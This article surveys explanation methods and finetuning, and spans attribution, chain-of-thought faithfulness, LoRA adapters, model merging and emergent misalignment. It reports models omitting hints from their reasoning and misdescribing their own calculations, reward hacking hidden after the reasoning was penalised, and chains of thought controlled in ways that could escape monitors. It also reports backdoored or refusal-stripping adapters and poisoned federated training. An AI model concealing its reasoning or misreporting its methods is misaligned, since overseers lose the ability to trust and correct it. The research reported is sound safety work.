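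Feature attribution gives each part of the input a number for its contribution to the output. Many attribution methods use Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing a group's winnings fairly among its members. If an input has n features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

Here v(S) is the network's score when it has only the features in S, and |S| is the number of features in S. The sum runs over every set that leaves out feature i. The first bracket is the share of all possible orders of the features in which exactly the features in S come before i. The second is how much the score changes when feature i joins S. The formula thus adds the features one by one in every possible order and averages the change that feature i makes.

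Take a network that scores loan applicants for risk from two features, a large debt and a missed payment:

| Features the network has | Risk score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 10 |
| Large debt only | 30 |
| Missed payment only | 20 |
| Both | 60 |

If the debt comes first, it raises the score by 20, from 10 to 30. If it comes second, it raises the score by 40, from 20 to 60. The debt's Shapley value is the average of these two changes, 30. The missed payment adds 10 if it comes first and 30 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 20. The two values add up to 50, the difference between this applicant's score of 60 and the starting score of 10.

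The calculation depends on how the software represents a missing feature. A network with an input for debt has to receive some number there. The software might put in zero, the average debt of all applicants, or the debts of randomly chosen applicants, and each choice can give different Shapley values for the same decision. The number of feature sets also doubles with every extra feature, so programs usually estimate the values from a sample of those sets.

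### Matching the outputs without matching the mechanism

An explanation can match a model's outputs perfectly (fidelity) without describing how the model produces them (faithfulness). One program could produce the four risk scores by starting at 10 and adding 20 for the debt, 10 for the missed payment and another 20 if both are present. Another could look the scores up in a stored table. Both would get the same Shapley values because the formula uses only the scores, but someone correcting the programs would have to change the arithmetic in the first and the table in the second.

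Suppose a network relies on the applicant's postcode, and most people with large debts live in the same few postcodes. A set of rules about debt could then match nearly all the network's past decisions. The rules would start to fail when people moved house, and they would hide a possible case of discrimination.

Meloux and colleagues call it underspecification when several explanations fit the same outputs equally well. They cite work in which researchers altered inputs so that the attribution changed arbitrarily while the network's prediction stayed the same. The prediction therefore does not determine the attribution.

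Looking inside the network reduces the problem but can mislead researchers in another way, because networks often have redundant parts that could each produce a behaviour alone. If a researcher switches off one of two such parts, the other takes over and the output does not change, so the researcher may wrongly conclude that the first part had no role. Different experiments may then lead to incompatible accounts of how the same network works.

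### Explanations of untrained networks

One way to test an explanation method is to apply it to a network that has learned nothing. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues did this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), which tested attributions for images that highlight the pixels that most affected the network's answer. The researchers replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, one layer after another, and recomputed the maps. Simple gradient maps changed a great deal, as they should. But the maps from some popular methods, including guided backpropagation, still looked much the same, with the outline of the bird or dog clearly visible. These methods were largely tracing edges in the picture, which a program can do without any knowledge of birds.

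Meloux and colleagues compare results like this to a demonstration in neuroscience. In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found areas of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The analysis had tested many points in the brain without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual threshold of 5 per cent, 1,000 tests on noise give about 50 false positives.

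Meloux and colleagues showed the same effect in a language model. They gave 300 sentences from film reviews to a version of BERT, a language model from 2018, with entirely random weights. Some of its activation patterns appeared to correlate with whether a review was favourable. A probe, a small classifier trained to read a property from activations, also did better than guessing. The network had learned nothing about reviews, but even random layers pass on information about which words a sentence contains, and the probe could learn from that. Correcting for the number of tests removes the chance correlations, but it doesn't solve the problem with the probe. The information the probe reads really is in the activations, and the mistake is to conclude that the network uses it.

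A proposed remedy is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would run the same method on the trained network and on several randomised copies, and accept a finding only if it is clearly stronger in the trained one. Twenty copies can be enough, because the chance of the trained network giving a stronger result than all 20 by luck is 1 in 21, or just under 5 per cent. For probes, the test eliminated some false discoveries and made many of the remaining effects much smaller.

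Other comparisons are sometimes more useful than a random network. Meloux and colleagues also suggest randomising only one part of a network, shuffling the labels in the data, or using a copy from partway through training. Updates can be checked against the base model in the same way. If a method finds a supposed effect of finetuning just as strongly in the base model, the finetuning did not cause it.

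They admit that passing such a test is a low bar. They also want researchers to specify in advance what an explanation is supposed to predict, report how often it fails, and report all explanations that fit equally well instead of picking one. These rules would not stop someone from choosing a question that suits a favourite explanation, but readers could see the choice. The proposal is not meant for exploratory work, in which researchers are still looking for ideas to test.

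### How a model described adding 36 and 59

A language model can give its reasons in fluent English, which is much easier to read than a list of Shapley values. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) compares one such explanation with the model's actual calculation. The researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, to add 36 and 59, and traced how its internal features contributed to the answer.

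The model used two paths at the same time. One estimated the total at roughly 92. The other worked out only the last digit, which is 5 when a number ending in 6 is added to a number ending in 9. The model answered 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

When the researchers asked the model how it had added 36 and 59, its answer described the method taught in school, which is to add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and then add the tens. This method is correct, but the researchers found no sign that the model had used it.

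The mismatch can arise without any intention to deceive. The model learned to explain addition from texts in which people explain it, and it learned to add because training rewarded correct predictions. Nothing in the training required the model's explanation to match its method. For the same reason, a finetuned model asked what its last training changed may just give a plausible guess, though some researchers now train models specifically to describe their own updates.

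### Hints that models use but do not mention

The model explained its addition only after it had answered. Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, in a text called a chain of thought. The model reads each token it has written before producing the next one, so this text can influence the answer, which gives more reason to take it seriously as an explanation. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought also treated them as a way to make models interpretable. Among papers on medical AI, 16 of 42 did.

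The usual test of a model's stated reasons is to add a hint to a question and see whether the written reasoning mentions it. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, asked three small language models multiple-choice questions without a hint, then repeated each question with a hint pointing to a different answer. The hint was either a sentence saying that a Stanford professor favoured that answer, a line of formatting code with the answer hidden in it, or black squares marking the answer. If the model switched to the suggested answer, the hint had almost certainly influenced it, so a complete explanation would mention the hint. The written reasoning left it out in at least 80 per cent of these cases, for every model and every type of hint.

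Those models had no special training in reasoning. Chua and Evans reported in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) that reasoning models mention such cues significantly more often. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 reasoning models, most of them with published weights, on 498 questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 answers across all models. When a hint changed the answer, the rate at which models acknowledged it ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted how often it acknowledged hints better than its size did.

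Users who see only the final answer learn much less. By a simple keyword count, the models acknowledged hints in about 87.5 per cent of their chains of thought but only 28.6 per cent of their final answers. Young takes this as a sign that models recognise the influence and then suppress it. But final answers are also much shorter, so some of the difference may come from leaving out detail of every kind. A companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), examined 10,506 cases in which a model followed a misleading hint. In 11.8 per cent of them, the model mentioned the hint in neither its chain of thought nor its final answer.

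These percentages depend heavily on who or what decides whether a model has "acknowledged" a hint. When Young applied three automatic methods to the same 10,276 cases, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints in which a person suggests the answer, two of the methods agreed hardly more often than they would by chance. This may explain why such hints had one of the lowest acknowledgement rates in *Lie to Me* but the highest in the companion paper. The wording and position of a hint also affect the rates, according to *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026).

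### Whether an omission makes an explanation unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava do not accept that their 80 per cent figure shows unfaithfulness. A short text cannot describe everything in a calculation spread over billions of weights. An explanation that leaves out the hint may be incomplete, but the steps it does describe may still contribute to the answer.

They tested this by taking explanations that did not mention the hint and replacing each with three dots. If the explanation had played no part in producing the answer, the model would have given the same answer without it. In many of the settings, the answer changed in more than a fifth of cases, and in one it changed in 60 per cent. They also used a method that makes a model unlearn a single step of its reasoning. For one of the models, Llama 3.2 3B, at least half of the explanations they could test this way contained a step that affected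 the answer.

In another experiment, the models had 16 attempts at an explanation. The probability that at least one mentioned the professor hint rose to almost 90 per cent for Google's Gemma 3 4B but stayed below 50 per cent for the other two models. Extra attempts made little difference with the black squares and the formatting code. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that some apparent unfaithfulness results from selective reporting.

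This may not help someone who reads only one explanation much. If each explanation had a 13 per cent chance of mentioning the hint, there would be about an 89 per cent chance that at least one in 16 mentioned it, but a single explanation would omit it about seven times out of eight. MYCIN's explanations were also incomplete, but they named the rule that led to the conclusion, whereas a chain of thought can leave out what changed the answer.

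### What happened when training penalised the written reasoning

Training can also make a chain of thought less informative. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes an estimate of this effect from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Google analysed a small training run for reward hacking, in which a model takes a shortcut to a high score without doing the task properly. The penalty for shortcuts in this run applied to the model's written reasoning.

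Over the course of the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, but Google found that signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves became 26 per cent more common. Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought that the penalty was working. The share of shortcuts missing from the reasoning rose from 11.2 per cent at the start to 36.4 per cent by the end.

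In a similar run where the penalty no longer depended on the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to mention them less often. However, the experiment involved one small run, not a finished product, and the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts at the end. Google cites the result as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

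Finetuning can change both what a model does and how openly it describes its behaviour in its reasoning. If the reasoning contains fewer troubling passages after an update, the model may have stopped misbehaving or just stopped mentioning it. A reviewer has to check the outputs to tell which.

### Why written reasoning is still useful evidence

METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) argues that many people have drawn too strong a conclusion from the hint experiments. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, agrees that nobody should take everything in a chain of thought at face value. But a safety team needs only enough information to notice when a model is doing something dangerous, not a record of every step, and METR's experiments suggest that chains of thought may provide enough.

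A hint such as "a professor thinks the answer is B" is simple enough for a model to act on without writing anything down. Planning a long series of actions is harder, and a model may need to write down intermediate steps, much as people use scratch paper for long division. METR therefore treats the chain of thought as a tool for the model. If the model cannot carry out a complicated plan without this tool, its notes are likely to contain traces of the plan, even if they are not a full or honest account of it.

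*the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, an online essay, also objects to how people use the early experiments. The most cited of these, by Turpin and colleagues in 2023, compared similar questions that differed in a biasing detail. The detail affected the answers, but none of the explanations mentioned it. This rules out the simple picture that the question determines the reasoning and the reasoning alone determines the answer, but the reasoning may still strongly influence the answer.

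METR's argument is weaker if models can control what they write in their notes. Cheng reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was better than any current model at controlling the content of its chain of thought. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark for this ability did not exist yet. A model with this ability may not use it to hide anything, but a reviewer would want to know about it before relying on the text.

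The argument also assumes that models need to write out long reasoning, which may not be true of newer designs. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (September 2026) relayed reports that OpenAI's Astra model would use recurrent depth. A network with recurrent depth can pass its activations through the same layers several times before it produces the next token, so it can do more of its reasoning in activations, which a reviewer can't read as text.

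## How an update changes behaviour, alone and combined with others

A model's own account of its training may be wrong, so a reviewer might prefer to examine the update itself. A LoRA adapter is far smaller than the network it modifies, but that doesn't necessarily make it easier to understand. Even in a network with two weights, the update doesn't show which behaviour the training was meant to change.

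### One training step with two weights

An example network multiplies two inputs by two weights and adds the results, with no bias and no ReLU. Both weights start at 1. The only training example is input A, (1, 0.5), with a target output of 2.5. The network outputs 1 × 1 + 1 × 0.5 = 1.5, which is 1 too low.

The loss is half the squared error, ½(output − target)². The gradient for each weight is the error times that weight's input, so the full gradient is −1 × (1, 0.5) = (−1, −0.5). Gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.4 subtracts 0.4 times the gradient from the weights, so the update is (0.4, 0.2) and the new weights are (1.4, 1.2).

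The output on A rises to 2.0, halfway to the target, but outputs on other inputs change too:

| Input | Overlap with A | Output before | Output after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = (1, 0.5) | 1.25 | 1.5 | 2.0 | +0.5 |
| B = (0.5, 1) | 1 | 1.5 | 1.9 | +0.4 |
| C = (1, −2) | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| D = (−1, 0) | −1 | −1 | −1.4 | −0.4 |

The overlap is the sum of the products of matching entries, so for A and B it is 1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 1. The general rule is

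change on another input = η × (target − output on A) × (overlap with A).

The output for B moved four-fifths as far as the output for A, even though training never used B. This spill-over is useful generalisation if A and B are two ways of asking the same question, and a side effect if they are different questions. The update (0.4, 0.2) is the same in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart. The training example can't be worked out from it either, because an input of (2, 1) with a target of 3.5 would have produced the same update.

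A similar rule applies to a single small training step in a real network. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) sets it out for language models. In place of the overlap between two inputs, it uses the overlap between their gradients, which list how much each weight affects the logits for each input:

K(x′, x) = ∇z(x′) ∇z(x)ᵀ.

Here z stands for the logits, and K is the empirical neural tangent kernel. In the two-weight network, the gradient of the output is the input, so K is the overlap in the table. In a model with 8 billion weights, each logit's gradient has 8 billion entries. The gradients for two texts that a person would consider unrelated may overlap a good deal, which is one way finetuning can generalise unexpectedly.

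K also changes as the weights change, so the rule becomes less reliable over many steps. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) cites evidence that the relative influence of one example on another stays roughly stable while a language model is being finetuned. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2022) tested 14 language tasks and found that finetuning often behaved as if K were fixed, provided the input included a meaningful prompt. The paper's theory covers only the early stages of training.

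### The same update on another base model

The two-weight update acts directly on the inputs. In a network with many layers, an update works through the base model's activations, so the same ΔW can have a very different effect on another base model.

Developers sometimes move an update to a newer base model to avoid repeating the finetuning. Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) tried this with two versions of Meta's Llama model in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*. They subtracted the weights of the base Llama 3.0 from those of its instruction-following version and added the difference to the base Llama 3.1. This raised Llama 3.1's score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, from 36.4 to 83.3 without any training. Meta's own instruction-following version of Llama 3.1 scored 80.5.

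The two Llama versions are evidently quite similar. To find out when transfer fails, the researchers took five checkpoints (saved copies) from different points in the training of another model, OLMo 2 7B. They finetuned each on the same 220,000 mathematics examples, then added the updates from the earlier checkpoints to the last one. The scores below are percentages on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The last checkpoint scored 65.5 before any update.

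| Where the update came from | Effect on its own checkpoint | Score of the last checkpoint with this update |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the first stage of training | 13.2 to 45.1 | 19.6 |
| Middle of the first stage | 19.4 to 50.7 | 17.3 |
| End of the first stage | 24.4 to 60.4 | 70.3 |
| Middle of the second stage | 64.5 to 75.7 | 77.1 |
| End of the second stage (the last checkpoint) | 65.5 to 75.5 | 75.5 |

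The earliest update raised the score of the model it came from by 32 points and lowered the last model's score by 46. A label such as "improves mathematics" would therefore have to name the base model to be true of this update. Lin and colleagues found that transfer works best between models that are close together in weight space. More finetuning on the same examples easily repaired the damage, raising the score from 19.6 to 78.6, but someone who skipped that step would have had a much worse model. An earlier review of an update is therefore weak evidence about its effect on a new base model, even if the update itself hasn't changed.

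### One update, infinitely many adapters

A LoRA adapter has a further ambiguity, because many pairs of matrices B and A have the same product. For any r × r matrix R that has an inverse,

BA = (BR)(R⁻¹A).

At rank 1, R is a single number. An entry of 2 in B and an entry of 3 in A contribute 6 to the update, as do 4 and 1.5, or −2 and −3. At higher ranks, R can also mix the columns of B with one another, with a compensating mix of the rows of A. Two files can therefore change the model in exactly the same way even if the contents of one column of B in the first file are spread over all the columns of B in the second. For this reason, it makes little sense to interpret a single row of A on its own.

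Han, Neri and colleagues (2026), in *W2T*, remove this ambiguity with a singular value decomposition, which rewrites the update as a sum of separate components,

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ.

Each vₖ is a pattern that the update detects in the incoming activations, uₖ is the pattern it adds to the output, and σₖ is the strength of the connection between them. Every factorisation of the same ΔW gives the same components, apart from the choice of signs and possible ties in strength. People can therefore compare adapters by their components, but to interpret a component they still need to know what its patterns represent in the base model.

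The ambiguity also causes trouble when people average adapters. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) points out that averaging the A matrices and the B matrices separately introduces cross terms, in which one adapter's B multiplies the other's A. Suppose one adapter stores B = 2 and A = 2, and another stores B = −2 and A = −2. Both contain the same update, BA = 4. Averaging the products preserves this update, but averaging the factors gives B = 0 and A = 0, so the update disappears.

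### How people share and reuse adapters

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) mapped the 1.86 million models then on Hugging Face, the largest public collection, as family trees of base models and their descendants. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), 7 per cent of downloads go to models modified at least twice from their original base, so a reviewer of such a model has more than one update to explain.

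*The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* (Liu, Je and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of LoRA adapters on the site in the hundreds of thousands. A census on 24 November 2026 found 8,530 adapter repositories for seven popular base models. *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?* (Kliukovkin, 2026) reports that 1 per cent of the 7,051 adapters with readable settings received 30 per cent of the past month's downloads. A careful review of those 70 or so adapters would therefore cover 30 per cent of the downloads, though not necessarily the same share of actual use.

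Such reviews seem to be rare. Lelle (2026) writes in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* that users often deploy adapters after little more than a quick check. Han and colleagues note that many adapters also come with incomplete descriptions. Kliukovkin examined 62 systems for running many adapters on one base model and found none that dealt with admitting untrusted adapters.

In exact arithmetic, merging an adapter into the base weights would not change the model's answers, but computers store weights with limited precision. In the common 16-bit format bfloat16, neighbouring values just above 1 are about 0.008 apart, so adding 0.003 to a weight of 1 leaves it at 1. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) compared the merged and separate forms of 51 finetuned models on 3,406 test prompts. The two forms gave the same answer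 on 92.4 to 99.1 per cent of prompts, and only 3 of the 51 models met a standard the researchers had set in advance. Reviewers should therefore test an update in the form people will use.

People also combine adapters to try to give one model several skills. Liu and colleagues tested whether adapters from the public collection help with this. They selected from 958 user-made adapters for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and measured average accuracy over 62 tasks, with 100 training examples available per task.

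| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Base model | 46.7% |
| Base model with a new adapter trained on the 100 examples | 65.7% |
| The new adapter merged with 30 public adapters | 67.5% |
| The new adapter merged with 30 adapters of random numbers | 67.2% |

Random adapters, which contain no knowledge of any task, helped almost as much as real ones. The researchers suspect that most of the gain came from the merging procedure, which seems to keep the model from fitting the few examples too closely. However, when they trained their own adapters on closely related tasks, these helped more than random ones. An improvement after a merge is therefore poor evidence that the added updates contain the knowledge described in their labels.

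### Adding updates together

The simplest way to merge models is to add several updates to the same base,

W = W₀ + λ₁ΔW₁ + λ₂ΔW₂ + …,

where each λ sets the strength of one update. In the two-weight network, the effects of two updates add up exactly. Large models often come close to this. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* describes finetuning one copy of a model to show a trait, such as flattering the user, and another to show its opposite. Subtracting one update from the other gives a direction in the space of weights, and moving a model along this direction strengthens or weakens the trait. The suggested reason is that updates are such small changes to the weights that their effects are roughly linear. The tests covered fairly simple tasks, with only a narrow check for side effects.

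A 2023 experiment, cited in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), measured how much performance is lost when updates for different tasks are added together. Pairs of updates kept 98.9 per cent of their specialised performance, and all eight together kept 91.2 per cent. A single model trained on all eight tasks kept 99.4 per cent.

The effects of updates stop adding up when an activation crosses a threshold. Suppose a unit outputs ReLU(s − 1), where s is the sum of its weighted inputs. It outputs 0 until s exceeds 1. For a particular input, the base model gives s = 0, one update adds 0.6 and another adds 0.7. Either update alone leaves the output at 0, but both together raise it to 0.3.

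| Updates | s | Output |
|---|---|---|
| First only | 0.6 | 0 |
| Second only | 0.7 | 0 |
| Both | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| Both at half strength | 0.65 | 0 |

Someone who tested each update alone would see no change in this unit's output and might conclude that combining them was safe. If the unit's output makes the model reveal a password, the model would reveal it only when the updates are combined. The effect also depends on the base model. If another base model already gave s = 0.5 for this input, the first update alone would produce an output of 0.1.

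Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. The 958 adapters in Liu and colleagues' collection form 458,403 pairs, and each pair can be combined at many different strengths. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, warns that merged models may behave unsafely in ways that none of their components do, and that nobody can test a merged model on every possible input.

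Merging can also weaken ordinary skills. In *Audit Before You Merge* (2026), researchers merged four adapters that had passed an audit into Llama 3.1 8B Instruct in sequence. Accuracy fell from 70.7 to 60.3 per cent on GSM8K and from 62.8 to 44.5 per cent on HumanEval, a programming test. When one of the four adapters was defective, accuracy on GSM8K fell by 21.7 percentage points instead of 10.5. Without the audit, the researchers could have blamed the merging method for damage caused by the defective adapter.

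Adding the updates at half strength avoided much of the loss, keeping the GSM8K score close to its original level. TIES, a method that drops the smallest changes, did the same. Where updates change a weight in opposite directions, TIES picks the dominant direction and averages only the changes that agree with it. This reduces conflicts between updates, but the merged model then contains an edited version of each update that nobody has tested alone.

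### Unwanted behaviour after a merge

The simplest danger is that a merged model can inherit a fault from one of its parts. One such fault is a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. *From Parameters to Feature Space* (2026) describes an attacker who controls the training data for one task and hides a backdoor in that task's update. The merged update is then the sum of a clean part and a backdoor part. The other contributors have done nothing wrong, and their own models show no sign of the backdoor.

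Zhou and Rodolà (2026), in *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, measured how much of a known fault remains after adapters are merged. They used one adapter trained on bad medical advice and another trained on risky financial advice, both of which also made the model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. When they merged the two in various proportions, the model kept 83 to 96 per cent of the general harmfulness that a weighted average of the two would predict. When they merged one of the harmful adapters in equal parts with a harmless one, only about 1 per cent remained.

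The harm the adapter had been trained to do faded more slowly than its general harmfulness. In a mixture with 40 per cent of the harmless adapter, a Qwen model kept 10 per cent of its general harmfulness and 37 per cent of its tendency to give bad medical advice. The trained harm outlasted the general harm by a statistically significant margin in 22 of 28 such comparisons, and the reverse never happened. A reviewer who checked the merged model only with general questions might approve it while it was still giving dangerous medical advice.

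The near-total loss at half strength also shows that behaviour need not shrink in proportion to an update. In the ReLU unit, too, halving both updates removes the output completely. Zhou and Rodolà did not establish whether such thresholds explain their results.

Merging can also weaken a model's refusals. In *When Skills Meet Safety*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) made 120 merged models from three bases and gave each 400 harmful requests. Adding an "uncensored" update, from a model altered to stop refusing, raised the rate of harmful answers from 20 to as much as 61 per cent in Qwen 2.5 7B, and from 17 to 54 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B. A mathematics update did not raise the rate in either model. But in Mistral 7B, which already gave harmful answers to 48 per cent of the requests, both updates raised the rate, to between 51 and 65 per cent.

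Even mixing a model with its own base can have this effect. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) reports that moving instruction-tuned models back towards their bases lowered their scores on a test of toxic language but hardly changed their scores on a test of hazardous knowledge. Merging can also restore a finetuned model's safety. *SafeMERGE* (2025) describes merging only the layers in which safety had deteriorated with the same layers of a safe model.

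In other cases, the unwanted behaviour was not visible in any of the parts. *Adapter Merging Reactivates Latent Reasoning Traces* (2026) found that combining ordinary adapters could make a model leak traces of reasoning, even though nobody had planted this behaviour. It attributes the leaks to conflicts in the last layers. An attacker can also cause such an effect deliberately. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) reports building models that refused harmful requests individually but gave harmful answers up to 85.4 per cent of the time once merged.

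Merging does not produce every ability that joint training would. Zhou and Rodolà also studied adapters that answer questions about another model's activations. In 23.7 per cent of cases, an adapter trained on two tasks together identified a word that the other model was concealing. Adapters trained on either task alone did so in at most 9.5 per cent of cases, and no merge of the two exceeded 12.6 per cent. Most of the jointly trained update lay in directions that no weighted sum of the two single-task updates could reach. A reviewer therefore can't assume that a merged model will behave like one trained on all the data at once.

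### Averages of updates that nobody sees

In federated learning, several organisations train one model without pooling their data. A server sends the current model to, say, ten hospitals. Each hospital finetunes it on its own records and returns the update, and the server adds the average,

ΔW = (ΔW₁ + ΔW₂ + … + ΔW₁₀) / 10,

to the model and sends out the result for another round. Many systems give more weight to hospitals with more data.

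Updates can reveal information about patients, so some systems hide them from the server. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) mentions homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer do arithmetic on encrypted numbers. If the keys are suitably arranged, the server can add up the updates without being able to read any of them. This protects patients but makes the updates harder to review. If two hospitals' average for a weight is 0.65, they may have sent 0.6 and 0.7, or 0 and 1.3, or −2 and 3.3. The average does not show what each hospital sent or whether their values were very different.

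Inspecting each hospital's update would not always solve the problem either. Lelle cites a 2026 study of federated finetuning in which poisoned examples made up less than 10 per cent of the data and were spread among honest participants. The resulting backdoor worked more than 85 per cent of the time, and existing defences failed to detect it because they are designed to identify malicious participants.

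Changes can also build up over several rounds. Suppose two hospitals' updates add 0.6 and 0.7 to the sum in the ReLU unit. Their average, 0.65, does not change the unit's output, so a test after the first round would not detect a problem. If the second round adds the same amount, the total added is 1.3 and the unit becomes active.

### Keeping contributions separate

One response to these problems is to stop adding updates into the same weights. *LoRA on the Go* (2025) describes a system that chooses relevant adapters for each input and gives the others almost no weight. The paper reports little destructive interference among the selected adapters. But the combination changes from one input to the next, so there is no single merged model to review.

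Another method, in *Rethinking Inter-LoRA Orthogonality in Adapter Merging* (2025), randomly assigns each output of a layer to at most one adapter. Two adapters then never add to the same output in that layer, which prevents the kind of sum that activated the ReLU unit. Later layers still receive the effects of both adapters.

FlexOlmo, a mixture-of-experts language model from the Allen Institute for AI and several universities, separates contributions more thoroughly. Each expert is trained on a different dataset. The developers first trained a public model with 7 billion weights. Each data owner then takes a copy and places a new expert beside the public one in every layer. The owner trains only the new expert and a list of numbers that determines which tokens the router sends to it. Everything else stays frozen, so experts that have never been trained together learn to work with the same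 public model.

The dataset owners hand over their experts but not their data. The final model has eight experts in each layer, one public and seven from the other datasets, and uses four for each token. To withdraw a dataset, the operator deletes its expert and the matching numbers in the router. This resembles deleting a rule from MYCIN more closely than anything possible with an ordinary merged model does.

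Shi and colleagues tested FlexOlmo on 31 tasks, using seven datasets that stood in for private ones. It averaged 52.4 points, compared with 42.4 for the public model and 47.6 for the best earlier method of combining separately trained models. In a smaller version with four experts, training without the frozen public expert lowered the average from 46.7 to 38.8. Keeping the data apart also lowered the score. The best version of the small FlexOlmo scored 47.8, while a model trained on all the data at once, using twice the computing, scored 51.5.

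When the researchers removed the news expert, the model became worse at writing news, but its performance on unrelated tasks hardly changed. A reviewer can remove a single contribution in the same way to test what it does alongside the others. However, the experts interact, because each layer combines the outputs of several experts and passes the result to the next layer. Seven removable experts allow 128 versions of the model, and a result from one version may not hold for another.

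An expert can also reveal some of its training data. The researchers gave the model the openings of 10,000 documents from the mathematics data, and it continued 0.7 per cent of them almost word for word, compared with 0.1 per cent for a model that had never seen the data. For sensitive data, the researchers recommend training methods that add noise to limit what the weights can reveal about any one record.

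If FlexOlmo gives a wrong answer about a recent event, switching off the news expert can show whether the answer depends on the news data. Someone would still have to examine billions of unlabelled weights to find out which articles were responsible, or what the expert learned from them.

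## What the training data reveals about an update

FlexOlmo's developers can't read what the news expert learned from its weights, but they do have the articles it was trained on. Most finetuning data is also ordinary text, often only a few thousand examples, so one person could read it all in a few weeks. A reviewer still needs to examine the weights, because experiments since 2025 have found that models also learn things that are hard or impossible to see in the data.

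### Insecure code and harmful advice

Betley and colleagues reported the best-known case in 2025. They finetuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. The model learned to write insecure code, as anyone who had read the data would have expected. But it also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. The researchers called this wider effect emergent misalignment, where "misalignment" means behavior that a model's developers did not want.

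*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the study's controls. A model finetuned on secure answers to the same requests did not become broadly misaligned. Neither did a model finetuned on the same insecure answers to requests for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. A reviewer who read only the answers could not have told which of the two datasets with insecure answers was harmful.

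*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the effect at OpenAI and extended it to bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. After training on wrong answers about car maintenance, GPT-4o was asked for quick ways to make money and suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong advice is harder to spot than obviously wrong advice, and it caused slightly more misalignment. In mixtures of good and bad examples, misalignment appeared when 25 per cent of the health advice or 75 per cent of the code was bad.

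Wang and colleagues attribute the effect to personas that a model learns to imitate from fiction and other text before finetuning. Strengthening a villainous persona makes bad advice about cars more likely, so gradient descent can lower the loss this way, but doing so also strengthens the persona's other habits. They found a sparse autoencoder feature that responds to the speech of morally questionable characters and was active in every misaligned model they examined. Adding the feature's direction to GPT-4o's activations made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the finetuned models' activations reduced their misalignment. This is good evidence that the feature helps cause the behaviour, though nine other features had similar effects.

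In *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, Giordani (2025) argues that finetuning instead weakens the effects of the model's earlier training in good behaviour. Giordani compared three versions of a Qwen programming model: one without this earlier training, one with it, and one finetuned further on insecure code. The first and third gave a harmful answer similar probabilities, while the second gave it a much lower probability. However, Wang and colleagues found about as much misalignment after finetuning a version of GPT-4o without safety training as after finetuning one with it. The version without safety training had still learned to be helpful, so this result weakens Giordani's explanation but doesn't rule it out.

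Giordani also compared the gradients from identical insecure answers with and without the educational request. The two sets were often unrelated or opposed, which suggests that the request affects what a model learns from an answer. Some of the opposition may come from the calculation, because Giordani first subtracted the gradients' shared average, which tends to put two groups on opposite sides of zero.

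### Details that a reader of the data would miss

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment in a Qwen model by finetuning it on risky financial advice. Training it on just 40 examples of good advice then seemed to cure it, and further training on bad advice no longer misaligned it. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and when the researchers made the lengths similar, they could misalign the model again. Someone comparing the quality of the advice might not have thought to check its length.

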